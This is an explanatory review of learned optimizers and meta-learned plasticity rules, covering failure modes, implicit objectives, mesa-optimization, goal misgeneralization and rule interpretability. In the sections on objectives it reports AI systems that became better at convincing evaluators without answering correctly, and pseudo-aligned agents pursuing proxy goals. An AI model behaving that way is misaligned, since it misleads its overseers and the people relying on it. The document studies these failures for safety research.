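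On its own, this resume buffer did harm. Early in meta-training, the optimizer is too poor to handle difficult late states, so errors build up and produce large, noisy meta-gradients. An optimizer meta-trained with the buffer alone transferred badly to language modelling. Huang and colleagues therefore added supervision from an expert, a hand-designed optimizer that guides the early part of meta-training. At each step, both optimizers propose new weights for the target network, and the program blends the proposals:

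w(n+1) = (1 − α) · w_expert + α · w_learned

As α rises from 0 to 1 over meta-training, the meta-loss shifts proportionally from how well the learned optimizer imitates the expert to how well it reduces the task's loss. The imitation part weights matching the direction of the expert's update at 0.7 and matching its size at 0.3. By the end, the expert has no influence, so the learned optimizer can outperform it or depart from it in other ways.

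The effect depended strongly on the optimizer's design. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after training a vision transformer for 50,000 steps:

| Optimizer | Ordinary meta-training | With ELO |
|---|---|---|
| Simple design, applied separately to each weight | 32.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.9% | 76.4% |

AdamW reached 74.0%. The simple optimizer, an enlarged version of the 197-parameter design, did very badly at 25 times its training horizon, but ELO recovered most of the lost performance. ELO had little to correct in Celo2, perhaps because Celo2's fixed operations already prevent much of what ELO corrects. An alternative to ELO that gradually lengthened the runs and also imitated an expert brought the simple optimizer to 67.7%.

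Celo2 with ELO beat Muon on the two GPT-2 models but lost to it on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. All three runs lasted between about 18,300 and 19,300 steps, so model size is a more likely reason for the loss than run length. ELO is good evidence that meta-training can increase the number of steps over which a learned optimizer works, but it does not remove the limit.

### When the outer loop goes wrong

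A rule can fail because the outer loop never found the rule that its meta-objective favours. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, demonstrated this with an outer loop that tunes a single number. The inner loop minimises

ℓ(w) = (w − 4) · (w − 3) · w²

which has a shallow valley at w = 0 and a deeper one near w = 3.5. Starting from w = −1.2, an optimizer with little momentum settles in the shallow valley, while one with slightly more momentum carries on into the deeper one. After a few steps, the loss changes smoothly with the momentum setting. After many steps, it jumps almost vertically at certain settings. These jumps are the cliffs in the meta-loss, and the meta-gradient there is enormous.

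Real networks behave similarly. Metz and colleagues trained a small network with Adam at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about 1%, and kept everything else the same. The weights followed similar paths at first but were far apart within 40 steps.

The bias from short segments, which Vicol and colleagues demonstrated on an artificial problem, also appears with real networks. In another experiment, an outer loop tuned Adam's learning rate for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, starting from 0.001, which is close to the best value. With short segments, the outer loop lowered the learning rate and made the meta-loss worse, whereas with segments of 1,000 steps or more, it raised the rate and improved the meta-loss. Both versions used the same total number of inner steps, so the error came from how the outer loop divided them.

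Their remedy estimates the gradient of a blurred meta-loss in two ways, by backpropagation and by evolution strategies, and gives more weight to the less noisy estimate:

g = ( g₁ / v₁ + g₂ / v₂ ) / ( 1 / v₁ + 1 / v₂ )

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two estimates. Early in meta-training, backpropagation had about 100,000 times less variance than evolution strategies. By the end, it had about 10²⁰ times more, so a method that relied on it alone would have failed. The outer loop also lengthened its segments gradually, from 50 steps to 10,000. Meta-training became much more stable, but the quality of the optimizer still varied with the random starting values of its parameters. Two optimizers selected by the same meta-objective can therefore differ considerably, even on the tasks they were selected for.

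### Learning not to adapt

An outer loop can also work as intended and produce an agent that doesn't learn during its lifetime. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) studies when this happens, using a choice between two options. One always gives a reward of 0. The other gives a random reward with mean μ, which is fixed within a lifetime but varies between lifetimes. Across lifetimes, μ has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σ_p. An agent makes T choices and can discover μ only by trying the uncertain option, which usually reduces its total reward.

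In the simplest case, a single try reveals μ exactly and loses 1 on average. The agent can then take the uncertain option whenever μ is positive, which earns it an average of about 0.083 per remaining choice across lifetimes when σ_p = 1. Exploring is therefore worthwhile only if the lifetime is longer than about 13 choices. When σ_p = 0.5, a positive μ is much rarer and smaller, so the lifetime must be longer than about 237 choices. Random variation in the payments raises these thresholds because one try is then not enough to judge μ.

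Lange and Sprekeler worked out the best strategy for many combinations of lifetime, task variety and noise. They found a sharp boundary between conditions where exploring is best and conditions where always taking the safe option is best. They then meta-trained LSTM agents on the same combinations, and the agents largely followed the theory. Agents trained with short lifetimes or little task variety always took the safe option, even in tests where the other option was better.

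Close to the boundary, the outcome also depended on chance. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with a lifetime of 100 choices, under conditions where exploring was slightly better. Some learned to explore, and others never tried the uncertain option. Both strategies earn similar scores there, so the meta-objective hardly favors either. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 networks behaved alike.

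These agents adapt through neural activity while their weights stay fixed, but the calculation involves only the score and the length of a lifetime, so it should apply to plastic networks as well. An agent selected for short lifetimes may keep its score per step when it runs for longer, yet miss rewards that are worth looking for only in a longer lifetime. Lange and Sprekeler warn that a strategy meta-learned for one lifetime length may not carry over to another. A developer who wants an agent to adapt over months therefore needs meta-training that rewards slow adaptation. Comparing several training runs can reveal whether some produced agents that do not adapt.

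| Failure | System | Evidence | Known remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control fails after the training horizon | Cart-pole networks with the ABCD rule or Oja's rule | Lifespan grew by 1.04 to 14.78 steps per extra step of horizon | Spiking neurons, with a horizon above about 400 steps |
| Reward stops at the training horizon | Four-legged robot with the ABCD rule | Networks with horizons of 250, 500 and 1,000 steps each stopped at their own horizon | Spiking neurons, though progress slowed with shorter horizons |
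| Weights diverge | Hebbian networks for walking robots | Instability in use | Weight normalization |
| Stored memories collapse | Hand-designed familiarity network | Accuracy fell below chance after about 100 patterns | Decay, which causes gradual forgetting |
| Results worsen on long runs | VeLO | Crystal-energy network did worse from 200,000 steps | Meta-training on later steps, as in ELO (not tested on VeLO) |
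| A finished run continues badly | VeLO | Letting the step count run on was the worst option on 52% of 620 tasks | Raising the planned number of steps |
| Training diverges | VeLO on language models | Many runs failed at 100 million parameters | Weight decay, which was not enough at 8 billion |
| Overfitting to the meta-training task | Small learned optimizer | Results on a second task improved, then worsened | More varied tasks, and tests on separate ones |
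| Meta-gradients explode or mislead | Outer loops that tune optimizers | Short segments moved Adam's learning rate the wrong way | Blurring the meta-loss and lengthening segments gradually |
| The agent does not learn to adapt | LSTM agents choosing between two options | Near the boundary, 1,000 networks split between two strategies | Longer lifetimes and more varied tasks |

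## Can a learned rule pursue something other than what it was selected for?

An outer loop selects a rule for its score, but the finished rule does not contain that score. As the rule runs, it may steadily increase some other quantity. For the simplest Hebbian rule, one line of calculus identifies that quantity.

### The implicit objective of a Hebbian rule

Consider a linear neuron, whose output is the weighted sum of its inputs, y = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + …. The quantity ½y² measures the power of its output. Raising the weight wᵢ slightly raises y in proportion to xᵢ, so the gradient of ½y² with respect to that weight is

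y · xᵢ

For a linear neuron with output y, the weight change in Hebb's rule is the gradient of ½y² multiplied by the learning rate. The rule therefore performs gradient ascent on output power, whether the outer loop selected it for walking, remembering or steering. This objective is implicit because the program never calculates ½y². *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) similarly describes Hebbian learning as gradient descent on an energy function.

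*Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation* (Brito and Gerstner, 2016) covers a wider family of rules, in which the weight change is x·f(w·x), where f is a function of the neuron's total input. Such a rule increases the average of F(w·x), where f is the slope of F, so reversing the sign of f reverses the objective. When Brito and Gerstner applied ten such rules to patches of natural photographs, seven produced edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, and the same seven with their signs reversed produced random-looking patterns. In Miconi's early experiments, networks with plasticity coefficients of either sign solved the same task, so meta-training does not always determine even whether a rule increases or decreases a given quantity.

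Oja's rule also has an implicit objective, although no goal is written into it. *Endogenous Regime Switching Driven by Scalar-Irreducible Learning Dynamics* (2026) shows that the rule's average weight changes always move a certain quantity in one direction. For the single synapse with an input of 1, the weight change is proportional to w − w³, the slope of ½w² − ¼w⁴. That function has equally high peaks at w = 1 and w = −1, so driving the wheel at full speed in reverse satisfies the implicit objective as well as driving it forward at full speed.

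Meta-training can make the implicit objective and the meta-objective agree in the training environments, but they can still conflict in others. Suppose a robot steers using a neuron that learns by Oja's rule. The neuron has two independent inputs, one from a lamp the robot should follow and one from a ceiling light. In every training lifetime, the lamp signal has variance 4 and the ceiling light signal has variance 1. From small positive starting weights, the neuron settles near (1, 0), and the robot follows the lamp. In another building, the ceiling light flickers with variance 9, so the weights settle near (0, 1) and the robot follows the flicker. The weight vector still has length 1, but the output variance has risen from 4 to 9. The implicit objective is therefore higher than it ever was in training, while the robot's score on the meta-objective has fallen sharply.

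Some rules have no implicit objective. *Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) shows that when a network mixes Hebbian and anti-Hebbian connections, its weight changes are generally not the gradient of any function. In a gradient, the effect of weight A on the change in weight B equals the effect of B on the change in A, and mixed signs break this symmetry. Najarro and Risi's ABCD rule has separately evolved coefficients for every connection, so it can mix signs in this way. There may then be no single quantity that the rule increases, in which case an engineer has to study the weight changes directly.

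### Where the objective sits during a lifetime

A plastic network's weakness depends on whether and how it receives the objective. The objective may be absent from its input, as it was for Najarro and Risi's robot, or it may be supplied as a reward or as the gradient of a stated loss.

When a learned rule receives no signal of the objective, what it implicitly pursues can diverge from the score it was selected for, and nothing corrects the difference, as with the robot that follows the flicker. The advantage is that nobody can redirect the network by tampering with its reward, but this also means its operators can't use a reward to correct it.

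Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, shows how much a network can learn from reward. In each trial, a network of 70 neurons sees two binary signals in a row, gives a binary answer and receives its error as a negative reward. There are 16 possible tasks, because each of the four pairs of signals can have either answer. Miconi withheld two of them, deciding whether the signals were the same and deciding whether they were different, and evolved the networks' starting weights and plasticity coefficients on the other 14. A lifetime consisted of 400 trials of one task, and the score was the average error over the last 100.

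After 1,000 generations, the networks could learn the withheld task within a lifetime. Before evolution, they learned little with the same plasticity rule, and one long lifetime of 1,000 successive tasks did not achieve what evolution did. Networks without plasticity failed even when Miconi doubled their size and withheld an easier task. The evolved networks could learn a task that the outer loop had never scored because the reward defined it. In use, a faulty sensor or an attacker who controlled the reward could define a task in the same way.

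A rule with a reward signal can also keep part of Hebb's implicit objective. In Miconi's network, each reward R changes the plastic weights in proportion to R·H, where H is an eligibility trace. The average of this product has two parts:

average of R·H = covariance of R and H + (average R) · (average H)

The covariance ties the weight change to reward, because it is positive when larger traces tend to precede higher rewards. The second part, the average reward times the average trace, changes the weight even if the connection has no influence on the reward. If the average reward is 0.5 and the average trace is 0.2, the connection drifts by 0.1 per trial, times the learning rate. A trace of ordinary activity, as in Backpropamine, usually has a nonzero average. Miconi instead built the trace from small random disturbances to each neuron's activity, which average to zero, so a constant reward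 produces no expected change. Kerr, Grayden and colleagues (2014) point out in *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning of Neural Firing Rates* that earlier models of reward learning in monkeys had assumed that no learning happens independently of reward.

The reward may also measure the wrong thing, which researchers call goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at answering correctly. A pair of reward functions is called unhackable if improving one can never worsen the other. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts a proof by Skalse and colleagues that, when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if one of the two functions is constant. Useful unhackable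 pairs do exist for more restricted sets of policies.

A gradient gives more information than a reward, but the rule still has to use it correctly. Suppose the gradient is g and the rule subtracts u from the weights. A small enough step lowers the loss if the dot product of g and u is positive. With g = (3, 1), flipping the sign of the second entry gives u = (3, −1) and a dot product of 8, so the loss still falls. Flipping the sign of the first entry instead gives a dot product of −8, and the loss rises.

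Ninou and colleagues studied what such reversals do over a whole training run. In their smallest network, the product of two weights, w₁·w₂, has to match a target. Under ordinary gradient descent, every solution is stable. When they reversed the updates to w₂, only solutions with w₂ larger in magnitude than w₁ remained stable. For a target of 1, the solution (0.5, 2) is stable, but a small disturbance drives the network away from (2, 0.5). The reversal also keeps w₁² + w₂² constant, so a network that starts at (0.5, 0.5) circles forever without reaching a solution.

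Larger networks tolerated some reversals, especially when the hidden layer was much wider than the input. Strong reversals made the weights of some networks chaotic and destroyed their performance. They sped up learning in other networks, because a temporary rise in the loss moved the weights off a plateau. The experiment shows that a network can receive the right gradient at every step and still move away from a solution. Ninou and colleagues chose the reversals by hand, so the experiment doesn't measure how often meta-training would produce them.

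The loss can also differ from what people want. In some fast-weight language models, for example, the inner loss measures how well the model recovers stored values rather than how well it predicts text.

### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the best-known account of this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. By this definition, a bottle cap isn't an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle, because the person who invented it did the searching for a good design.

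A training process is an optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues call its criterion the base objective. Sometimes the network it produces also runs a search. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word used as the opposite of "meta") and the criterion of its search the mesa-objective. With θ for the network's parameters and π for its policy, the two searches are

θ* = the θ whose policy π(θ) scores best on the base objective

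π(θ) = the policy that scores best on the mesa-objective under θ

The outer search selects policies only by their results, so it can't distinguish between two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that learned to reach doors goes to a door, while one that learned to reach red things goes to a red object. They call the latter agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in general.

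Despite its title, the paper is not mainly about learned optimizers like VeLO. When designers ask for an optimizer and train for one, Hubinger and colleagues call it meta-optimization. Their concern is search that arises because it helps with some other task. They expect this to be more likely when tasks are varied, and they illustrate the point with a simple model. A training process has P units of effort to spend on N kinds of situation. Giving the network an internal search worth x units in every situation costs f(x), and what remains is spread across the situations, so each one receives

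(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose an internal search uses 100 units in total and returns 5 in each kind of situation. With 10 kinds of situation, it uses 10 units per kind, which is more than it returns. With 1,000 kinds, it uses only 0.1 per kind. Chalmers's experiment and many later ones suggest that rules transfer better when they are trained on varied tasks. If this model is right, the same variety also makes an internal search more worthwhile. Hubinger and colleagues say the model makes many questionable simplifications, and nobody has measured how much a search would use in plastic networks.

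### Does a plastic network fit the description?

The strongest reason to think a learned rule can pursue a different objective is that plasticity gives a network lasting memory. Hubinger and colleagues argue that stored information makes internal search more likely, because a network can then build on earlier calculations. In 2019, they described networks that keep such information across episodes as completely hypothetical, but plastic networks do this when they keep their weights from one task to the next. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar proved that a large plastic network can approximate any learning procedure, including those that search.

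Some existing systems come close to having a mesa-objective, an objective of their own. Miconi's network searches by trying random variations and keeping what earns reward, but a person wrote the search and supplied the reward. In Backpropamine, the network produces its own modulating signal, so the outer loop has more influence over what counts as success. The reinforcement learning rule of Oh and colleagues comes closer still, since gradient descent searches for weights that meet targets set by a learned network. Lange and Sprekeler's agents learn through recurrent activity, and Hubinger and colleagues considered agents of this kind the closest thing to mesa-optimizers in research at the time.

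A fixed local formula doesn't meet the definition. The ABCD rule never compares alternatives and represents no score. Its implicit objective, if it has one, exists in a mathematician's analysis of the rule, much as someone could describe a bottle cap as maximising the water in the bottle. The line is harder to draw for Hebb's rule, because it makes the same weight changes as a program that represents ½y² and performs gradient ascent on it. The definition separates the two by whether the system represents the objective explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the problem they worry about.

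A learned rule can therefore steer a system towards the wrong target even without performing search. The robot that follows a flickering light has no mesa-objective, but it moves towards the wrong light as reliably as it used to move towards the right one.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason for concern specific to long lifetimes. A mesa-optimizer may at first find only a simple strategy that happens to serve the base objective, and later discover a more complicated one that does not. They count a longer running time and a larger store of memories as changes from the training conditions. A plastic network undergoes both in ordinary use, even if its surroundings stay the same.

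### Learning within a lifetime in brain-like systems

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's view of the brain as two interacting systems. A learning subsystem acquires knowledge and skills during life, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem supplies the rewards and priorities that shape this learning. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that future programmers could build AI with a similar design, including a reward function in the code, and that nobody yet knows how to write one that would make the system care about people.

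Byrnes therefore defines outer and inner alignment differently from Hubinger and colleagues. In the series chapter *The technical alignment problem*, outer alignment means that the innate rewards reflect how well the system is following its designer's intentions. Inner alignment means that how appealing the system finds an imagined plan matches the rewards the plan would bring. Inner alignment can fail during the system's lifetime even if the reward function never changes, because the system's ideas about the world keep changing.

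The main disagreement is over who writes the learning algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who may choose not to have children. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes instead compares the genome to code that programmers write, with an outer loop perhaps tuning some of its settings, so the inner algorithm remains mostly human-designed and readable. Miconi's network combines elements of both, because he wrote the plasticity rule by hand but evolved thousands of starting weights and plasticity coefficients. Even when the rule is readable, reading it isn't enough to determine what the network will seek after a long lifetime, which in Byrnes's picture depends on experience as well as on the code.

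These arguments concern systems that nobody has built. Miconi's network of 70 neurons learns from reward, which supports the claim that reward can direct lifetime learning. The experiment has little bearing on the mismatch that worries Byrnes, because there is no evidence that the network imagines plans.

### Losing a skill or using it for a different goal

A network that performs badly in new conditions may have lost its competence, or it may be competently pursuing a different goal. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that Langosco and colleagues, who drew this distinction in 2022, called the first case capability misgeneralization and the second goal misgeneralization.

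In their best-known experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent avoided obstacles as skilfully as before but went to where the coin used to be. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes two similar cases. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a red expert bot. When an "anti-expert" replaced the bot and visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it despite signs of negative reward. This last case shows that an agent may not use a reward signal even when it is given one during its lifetime.

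In each case, the reward in training was correct but was consistent with more than one goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example that doesn't involve movement. An agent trained on perfectly accurate labels to tell correct code from incorrect code may learn either to judge correctness or to predict what a human engineer would say. The two policies agree on all the training data but differ on code written to fool the engineer.

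Training can include situations where the intended goal and the learned goal lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses an adversary that chooses environments where the agent has high regret, meaning that it earns much less reward than it could have. An agent that always runs to the usual corner has high regret when the reward is elsewhere, so the adversary presents more such environments. This reduced goal misgeneralization. Training for the worst expected reward instead can fail, because the worst case may be an environment where no agent can earn much. For a plastic network, the adversary would have to vary the length and order of experience as well as the surroundings.

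The nearest case from meta-learning is a second experiment by Lange and Sprekeler. Their agents moved around a six-by-six grid with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, while the medium and large ones moved to new places in each lifetime, so the agents had to find them by trial and error. Agents meta-trained on short lifetimes repeatedly walked straight to the small reward, even in lifetimes of 100 steps, where agents trained on longer lifetimes explored first and earned more. The short-lifetime agents could still navigate. They can be described as pursuing the small reward instead of the total, or as never having learned to explore, and the experiment can't distinguish between these descriptions. The agents' weights were also fixed during each lifetime.

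| Case | Skill kept? | Different goal? | Weights change in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole networks past their training horizon | No | No sign of one | Yes |
| Four-legged robot on its back | No | No sign of one | Yes |
| Agent with a moved coin | Yes | The coin's usual place | No |
| Agent following the anti-expert | Yes | Following the red bot | No |
| Grid agents trained on short lifetimes | Yes | Perhaps the small reward | No |
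| Robot following the flicker (constructed example) | Yes | The stronger signal | Yes |

None of the experiments on plastic networks described so far shows a network switching to a different goal and pursuing it competently. Most could not have detected such a switch, because they recorded distance, reward or time before failure, which fall in much the same way whether a robot stumbles or walks steadily to the wrong place. Finding an objective that fits the new behaviour is not enough either because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, any behaviour maximises an objective that gives 1 for doing exactly what the system did and 0 for everything else. To show a changed goal, researchers would have to name the alternative in advance and then check that the network still reaches it when they move the target or block the usual route.

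## Can a discovered rule be read?

People can sometimes predict how a network might go wrong by reading its rule's formula. For example, someone who knew that a robot steered with Oja's rule could work out that a strong enough flicker would draw it away from the lamp. Most discovered rules are much harder to read. A learned optimizer is a network with hundreds or thousands of parameters that have no obvious meaning, and Najarro and Risi's walking robot has a separate ABCD rule for each of its 12,288 connections.

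### Taking a trained optimizer apart

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, analysed optimizers that receive only the gradient. Each is a small recurrent network that runs separately for every weight in the target network. At step k, it combines its internal state h, a list of numbers, with the gradient g, and then changes the weight x:

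h(k+1) = F(h(k), g(k))

x(k+1) = x(k) + r · h(k+1)

F is the recurrent network, and r is a fixed list of coefficients that turns the state into a weight change.

The analysis begins by holding the state fixed, feeding in a range of gradients and plotting the weight change each produces. Familiar optimizers give recognisable curves. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. Momentum shifts the line up or down, because earlier gradients add a constant amount to each weight change. RMSProp, which divides each gradient by the typical size of recent ones, changes the slope.

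These curves describe one state at a time, so the researchers also studied how the state changes. They searched numerically for fixed points, which are states that F leaves unchanged as long as the gradient stays constant. Close to a fixed point, a linear approximation can replace F, and the state then separates into independent components that each follow

v(k+1) = β · v(k) + α · g(k) + constant

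This is the formula for momentum. Each β is an eigenvalue of the linear approximation, and its size determines how long the component retains past gradients. α is the component's learning rate.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this method to four small tasks: linear regression with five parameters, a two-parameter test function with a curved valley, a network with 8,577 parameters that separates two crescents of points, and an image network with 82,250 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. For each task, they analysed the best optimizer they had meta-trained. All four had a lower average training loss than momentum, RMSProp and Adam, even though the researchers had tuned those by trying 2,500 settings.

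They found momentum in all four. In one optimizer for linear regression, a single component dominated, and its α and β matched the best possible momentum settings, which can be calculated exactly for this task. Running that component alone reproduced the whole optimizer almost perfectly. With more meta-training, the optimizer outperformed momentum.

The other mechanisms were also mostly familiar. The update curves usually flattened for large gradients, as in clipping, and the optimizer for the curved valley made the most use of this. For linear regression and digit recognition, the state followed a set path even when the gradient was zero. Moving along this path raised and then lowered the learning rate without changing the weight, so the optimizer had a built-in learning-rate schedule. The optimizers also reduced their learning rate after a series of large gradients. RMSProp has a similar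 effect, but in these optimizers it occurred because large gradients pulled the state towards other fixed points, where the update curve was less steep.

The digit optimizer was harder to explain. Its state could settle anywhere along a line of fixed points, and several components contributed to momentum. Its update curve also bent back, so a very large gradient changed the weight less than a moderately large one. This happened in several optimizers trained from different random starts, but the researchers could not find a purpose for it. The optimizer used different learning rates for different layers, though the researchers cautioned that it may have been responding to something else that varies between layers. They identified individual mechanisms but could not fully explain how these work together.

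The analysis is also limited to conditions close to those in meta-training. The linear approximation holds only near fixed points, and the researchers looked for fixed points only within the range of gradients that each task produced. If a new task produces gradients ten times larger, the optimizer will operate on a part of the curve outside the analysis. An engineer can check for this easily by recording the new gradients and extending the plot.

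### Larger optimizers

VeLO is much harder to analyse this way, because each weight's update curve also depends on an LSTM that operates on the whole block of weights. No published study appears to have linearized VeLO as Maheswaranathan and colleagues linearized their smaller optimizers.

Metz and colleagues instead studied VeLO by observing its behaviour. They used it to train Transformers with widths from 32 to 512 units and measured the size of its steps. VeLO took smaller steps in larger models, just as engineers choose smaller steps for larger models when they tune a hand-designed optimizer. But the difference between the smallest and largest steps grew in the middle of training, which the researchers had not seen in any hand-designed optimizer. When VeLO took over the training of an image classifier from Adam, the loss jumped, but VeLO recovered. After 12,000 steps, the result was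 better than continuing with Adam but worse than training with VeLO from random weights for 12,000 steps.

Experiments like these show what an optimizer does in the cases tested, but not why, so they give little basis for predicting where a pattern will stop holding. Another approach is to learn less of the optimizer, so that there is less to explain. Celo2 uses fixed operations to determine the size of each step, so only the direction depends on the learned network.

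### Searching only among readable formulas

Researchers can restrict the outer loop to formulas that people can read, instead of interpreting a network afterwards. Perin and colleagues did this by making each layer's local loss, which its updates reduce, a weighted sum of simple terms. Each term is a single number formed by multiplying up to four factors chosen from the layer's inputs X, weights W and outputs Y, with repeats allowed. For example, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the version they used for digit recognition, a layer can also use quantities from the next layer, and the last two layers can use the correct labels. This gives 24 candidate terms for the first layer, 40 for the second and 24 for the third.

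For the last layer, the two largest terms give

L₃ = −0.0250 · ŷᵀW₃Y₂ − 0.0188 · ŷ·Y₃

Here ŷ is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, Y₂ is the activity of the second layer, and Y₃ holds the logarithms of the probabilities that the network assigns to the digits. Taking the gradient shows how this loss changes the connection from neuron j to digit i:

Δw_ij ∝ 0.0250 · ŷ_i · y_j + 0.0188 · (ŷ_i − p_i) · y_j

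where y_j is the activity of neuron j and p_i is the probability assigned to digit i. The first part is Hebb's rule, with the correct label in place of the receiving neuron's activity. The second part is the delta rule, which stops changing the weights once the network is certain of the right answer.

With these two terms alone, the weights would never settle. The delta-rule part doesn't change the total weight of the connections from neuron j to all the digits, because the values of ŷ_i − p_i always add up to zero. The Hebbian part increases this total in proportion to 0.0250 · y_j, and y_j can't be negative in this network. The total therefore grows whenever the neuron is active, with no upper limit. This may not make the network's answers worse, because adding the same amount to every digit's score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

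The complete rule may behave differently, because Perin and colleagues print only the largest terms to keep the formulas legible. One of the 22 omitted terms could shrink the weights, as a ‖W₃‖² term with a positive coefficient would, so the printed formula isn't enough to tell whether the weights stay bounded.

The first layer has no access to the labels, and its largest terms mostly affect the level of activity:

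| Term | Coefficient (× 10⁻⁵) | Effect of reducing the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ‖W₁ᵀY₁‖² | 16.9 | Restrains growth |
| Y₁·(Y₁ + W₁X) | −15.6 | Increases activity |
| ‖W₁X‖² | −8.94 | Increases output power before the activation function, as Hebb's rule does |
| Y₂·(Y₂ + W₂Y₁) | −1.48 | Increases activity in the next layer |
| ‖W₁‖² | 1.37 | Shrinks the weights |
| ‖X‖²·‖Y₁‖² | −1.20 | Increases activity, especially for strong inputs |

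Perin and colleagues suggest that the term involving the next layer partly replaces the error signal that backpropagation would send back.

The size of a coefficient can be a poor guide to a term's importance. The last coefficient in the table is the smallest, but it multiplies ‖X‖², the sum of 28 squared inputs. If each input has a variance of 1, this sum averages about 28, which makes the effective coefficient on ‖Y₁‖² about 34. Dropping terms with small coefficients could remove something important. One way to test this is to run the printed terms alone and see whether the network still reaches the full rule's accuracy of 67%.

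A readable formula can also fail to transfer. The printed terms don't depend explicitly on the number of neurons, but when Perin and colleagues doubled the first layer from 16 neurons to 32, accuracy fell and training appeared less stable. They also gave every layer access to all later layers, which meant the search could express backpropagation exactly, but the rules it found did worse than those with access to only the next layer. A discovered formula therefore reflects the limits of the search as well as the requirements of the task.

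A rule built from simple terms can still be hard to interpret. In *Discovering plasticity rules that organize and maintain neural circuits*, the search produced rules with so many terms that the researchers found them hard to interpret and had to perturb individual terms to find out which ones mattered. Different random starts also tended to produce different rules.

### Evolved formulas

Evolutionary search can find a short, familiar formula when few other rules would score well. In *A meta-learning approach to (re)discover plasticity rules*, Confavreux, Zenke and colleagues used it to set the coefficients of 27 terms, each a product of powers from 0 to 2 of the input, the output and the weight. The score measured how close a neuron's final weights came to the direction in which its inputs varied most. From random starting coefficients, the search found Oja's rule, with a coefficient of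 1 for input times output, −1 for squared output times weight, and about zero for everything else. It succeeded with up to 100 inputs. *Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (2022) also aimed for simple rules, by sharing coefficients between connections and starting each lifetime from new random weights.

Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks*, let evolution build the formulas itself. Their program represents a formula as a graph of arithmetic operations. Mutations change an operation or its inputs, and the fixed size of the graph limits the formula's length. In one experiment, a spiking neuron had to sort input patterns into two classes, and received a reward R of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With E for the connection's eligibility trace, the rules included:

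| Weight change | Fitness |
|---|---|
| η · (R − 1) · E | 216.2 |
| η · (1 + R·R̄) · (R − 1) · E | 234.2 |
| η · (R − R̄_abs) · E | 242.0 |

R̄ is a running average of the reward, and R̄_abs is a running average of its absolute size.

We can use the first formula to predict what happens over long lifetimes. After a correct answer, R − 1 is zero, so the weights don't change. A network that answers everything correctly will keep its weights for as long as it continues to do so, even long after the training horizon. Doubling the rewards would break this stability, because R − 1 would then equal 1 after a correct answer and the weights would keep changing even if the network made no mistakes.

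The second rule makes smaller corrections as the network improves. The third looks different but eventually does almost the same as the first, because every reward has an absolute value of 1 and R̄_abs therefore approaches 1. If R̄_abs starts at zero, the network initially learns from both correct and wrong answers, and later only from wrong ones.

### Fewer rules to read

The rules in Najarro and Risi's robot are short formulas, but there are too many to examine individually. If connections shared rules, there would be fewer to read. Sharing might also help the robot cope with new conditions, an idea known as the genomic bottleneck hypothesis.

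In *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020) evolved a small set of rules together with the assignment of rules to connections. They tried one rule for every 32, 64, 128 or 256 connections, and a single rule for the whole network. The robot travelled between −1 and 3 units on its standard body with shared rules, compared with 928 units when each connection had its own rule, and sharing also failed on the racing car.

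The outer loop had barely learned which rule to assign to each connection. All the rules remained about equally likely, so each connection received one almost at random. With a search method that adjusts its step size for each parameter, the robot managed 555 units with 128 connections per rule. Palm and colleagues concluded that choosing rules is hard without knowing which connections will use them, and that assigning connections is hard until the rules are good.

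Pedersen and Risi (2021), in *Evolving and Merging Hebbian Learning Rules*, avoided this problem by starting with a separate rule for every connection, then periodically merging similar rules and evolving the smaller set. This reduced 12,288 rules to 384 and produced a more robust robot. Each remaining rule covered 32 connections on average, a level of sharing at which the direct search had failed completely. That failure is therefore stronger evidence against the search method than against the bottleneck hypothesis.

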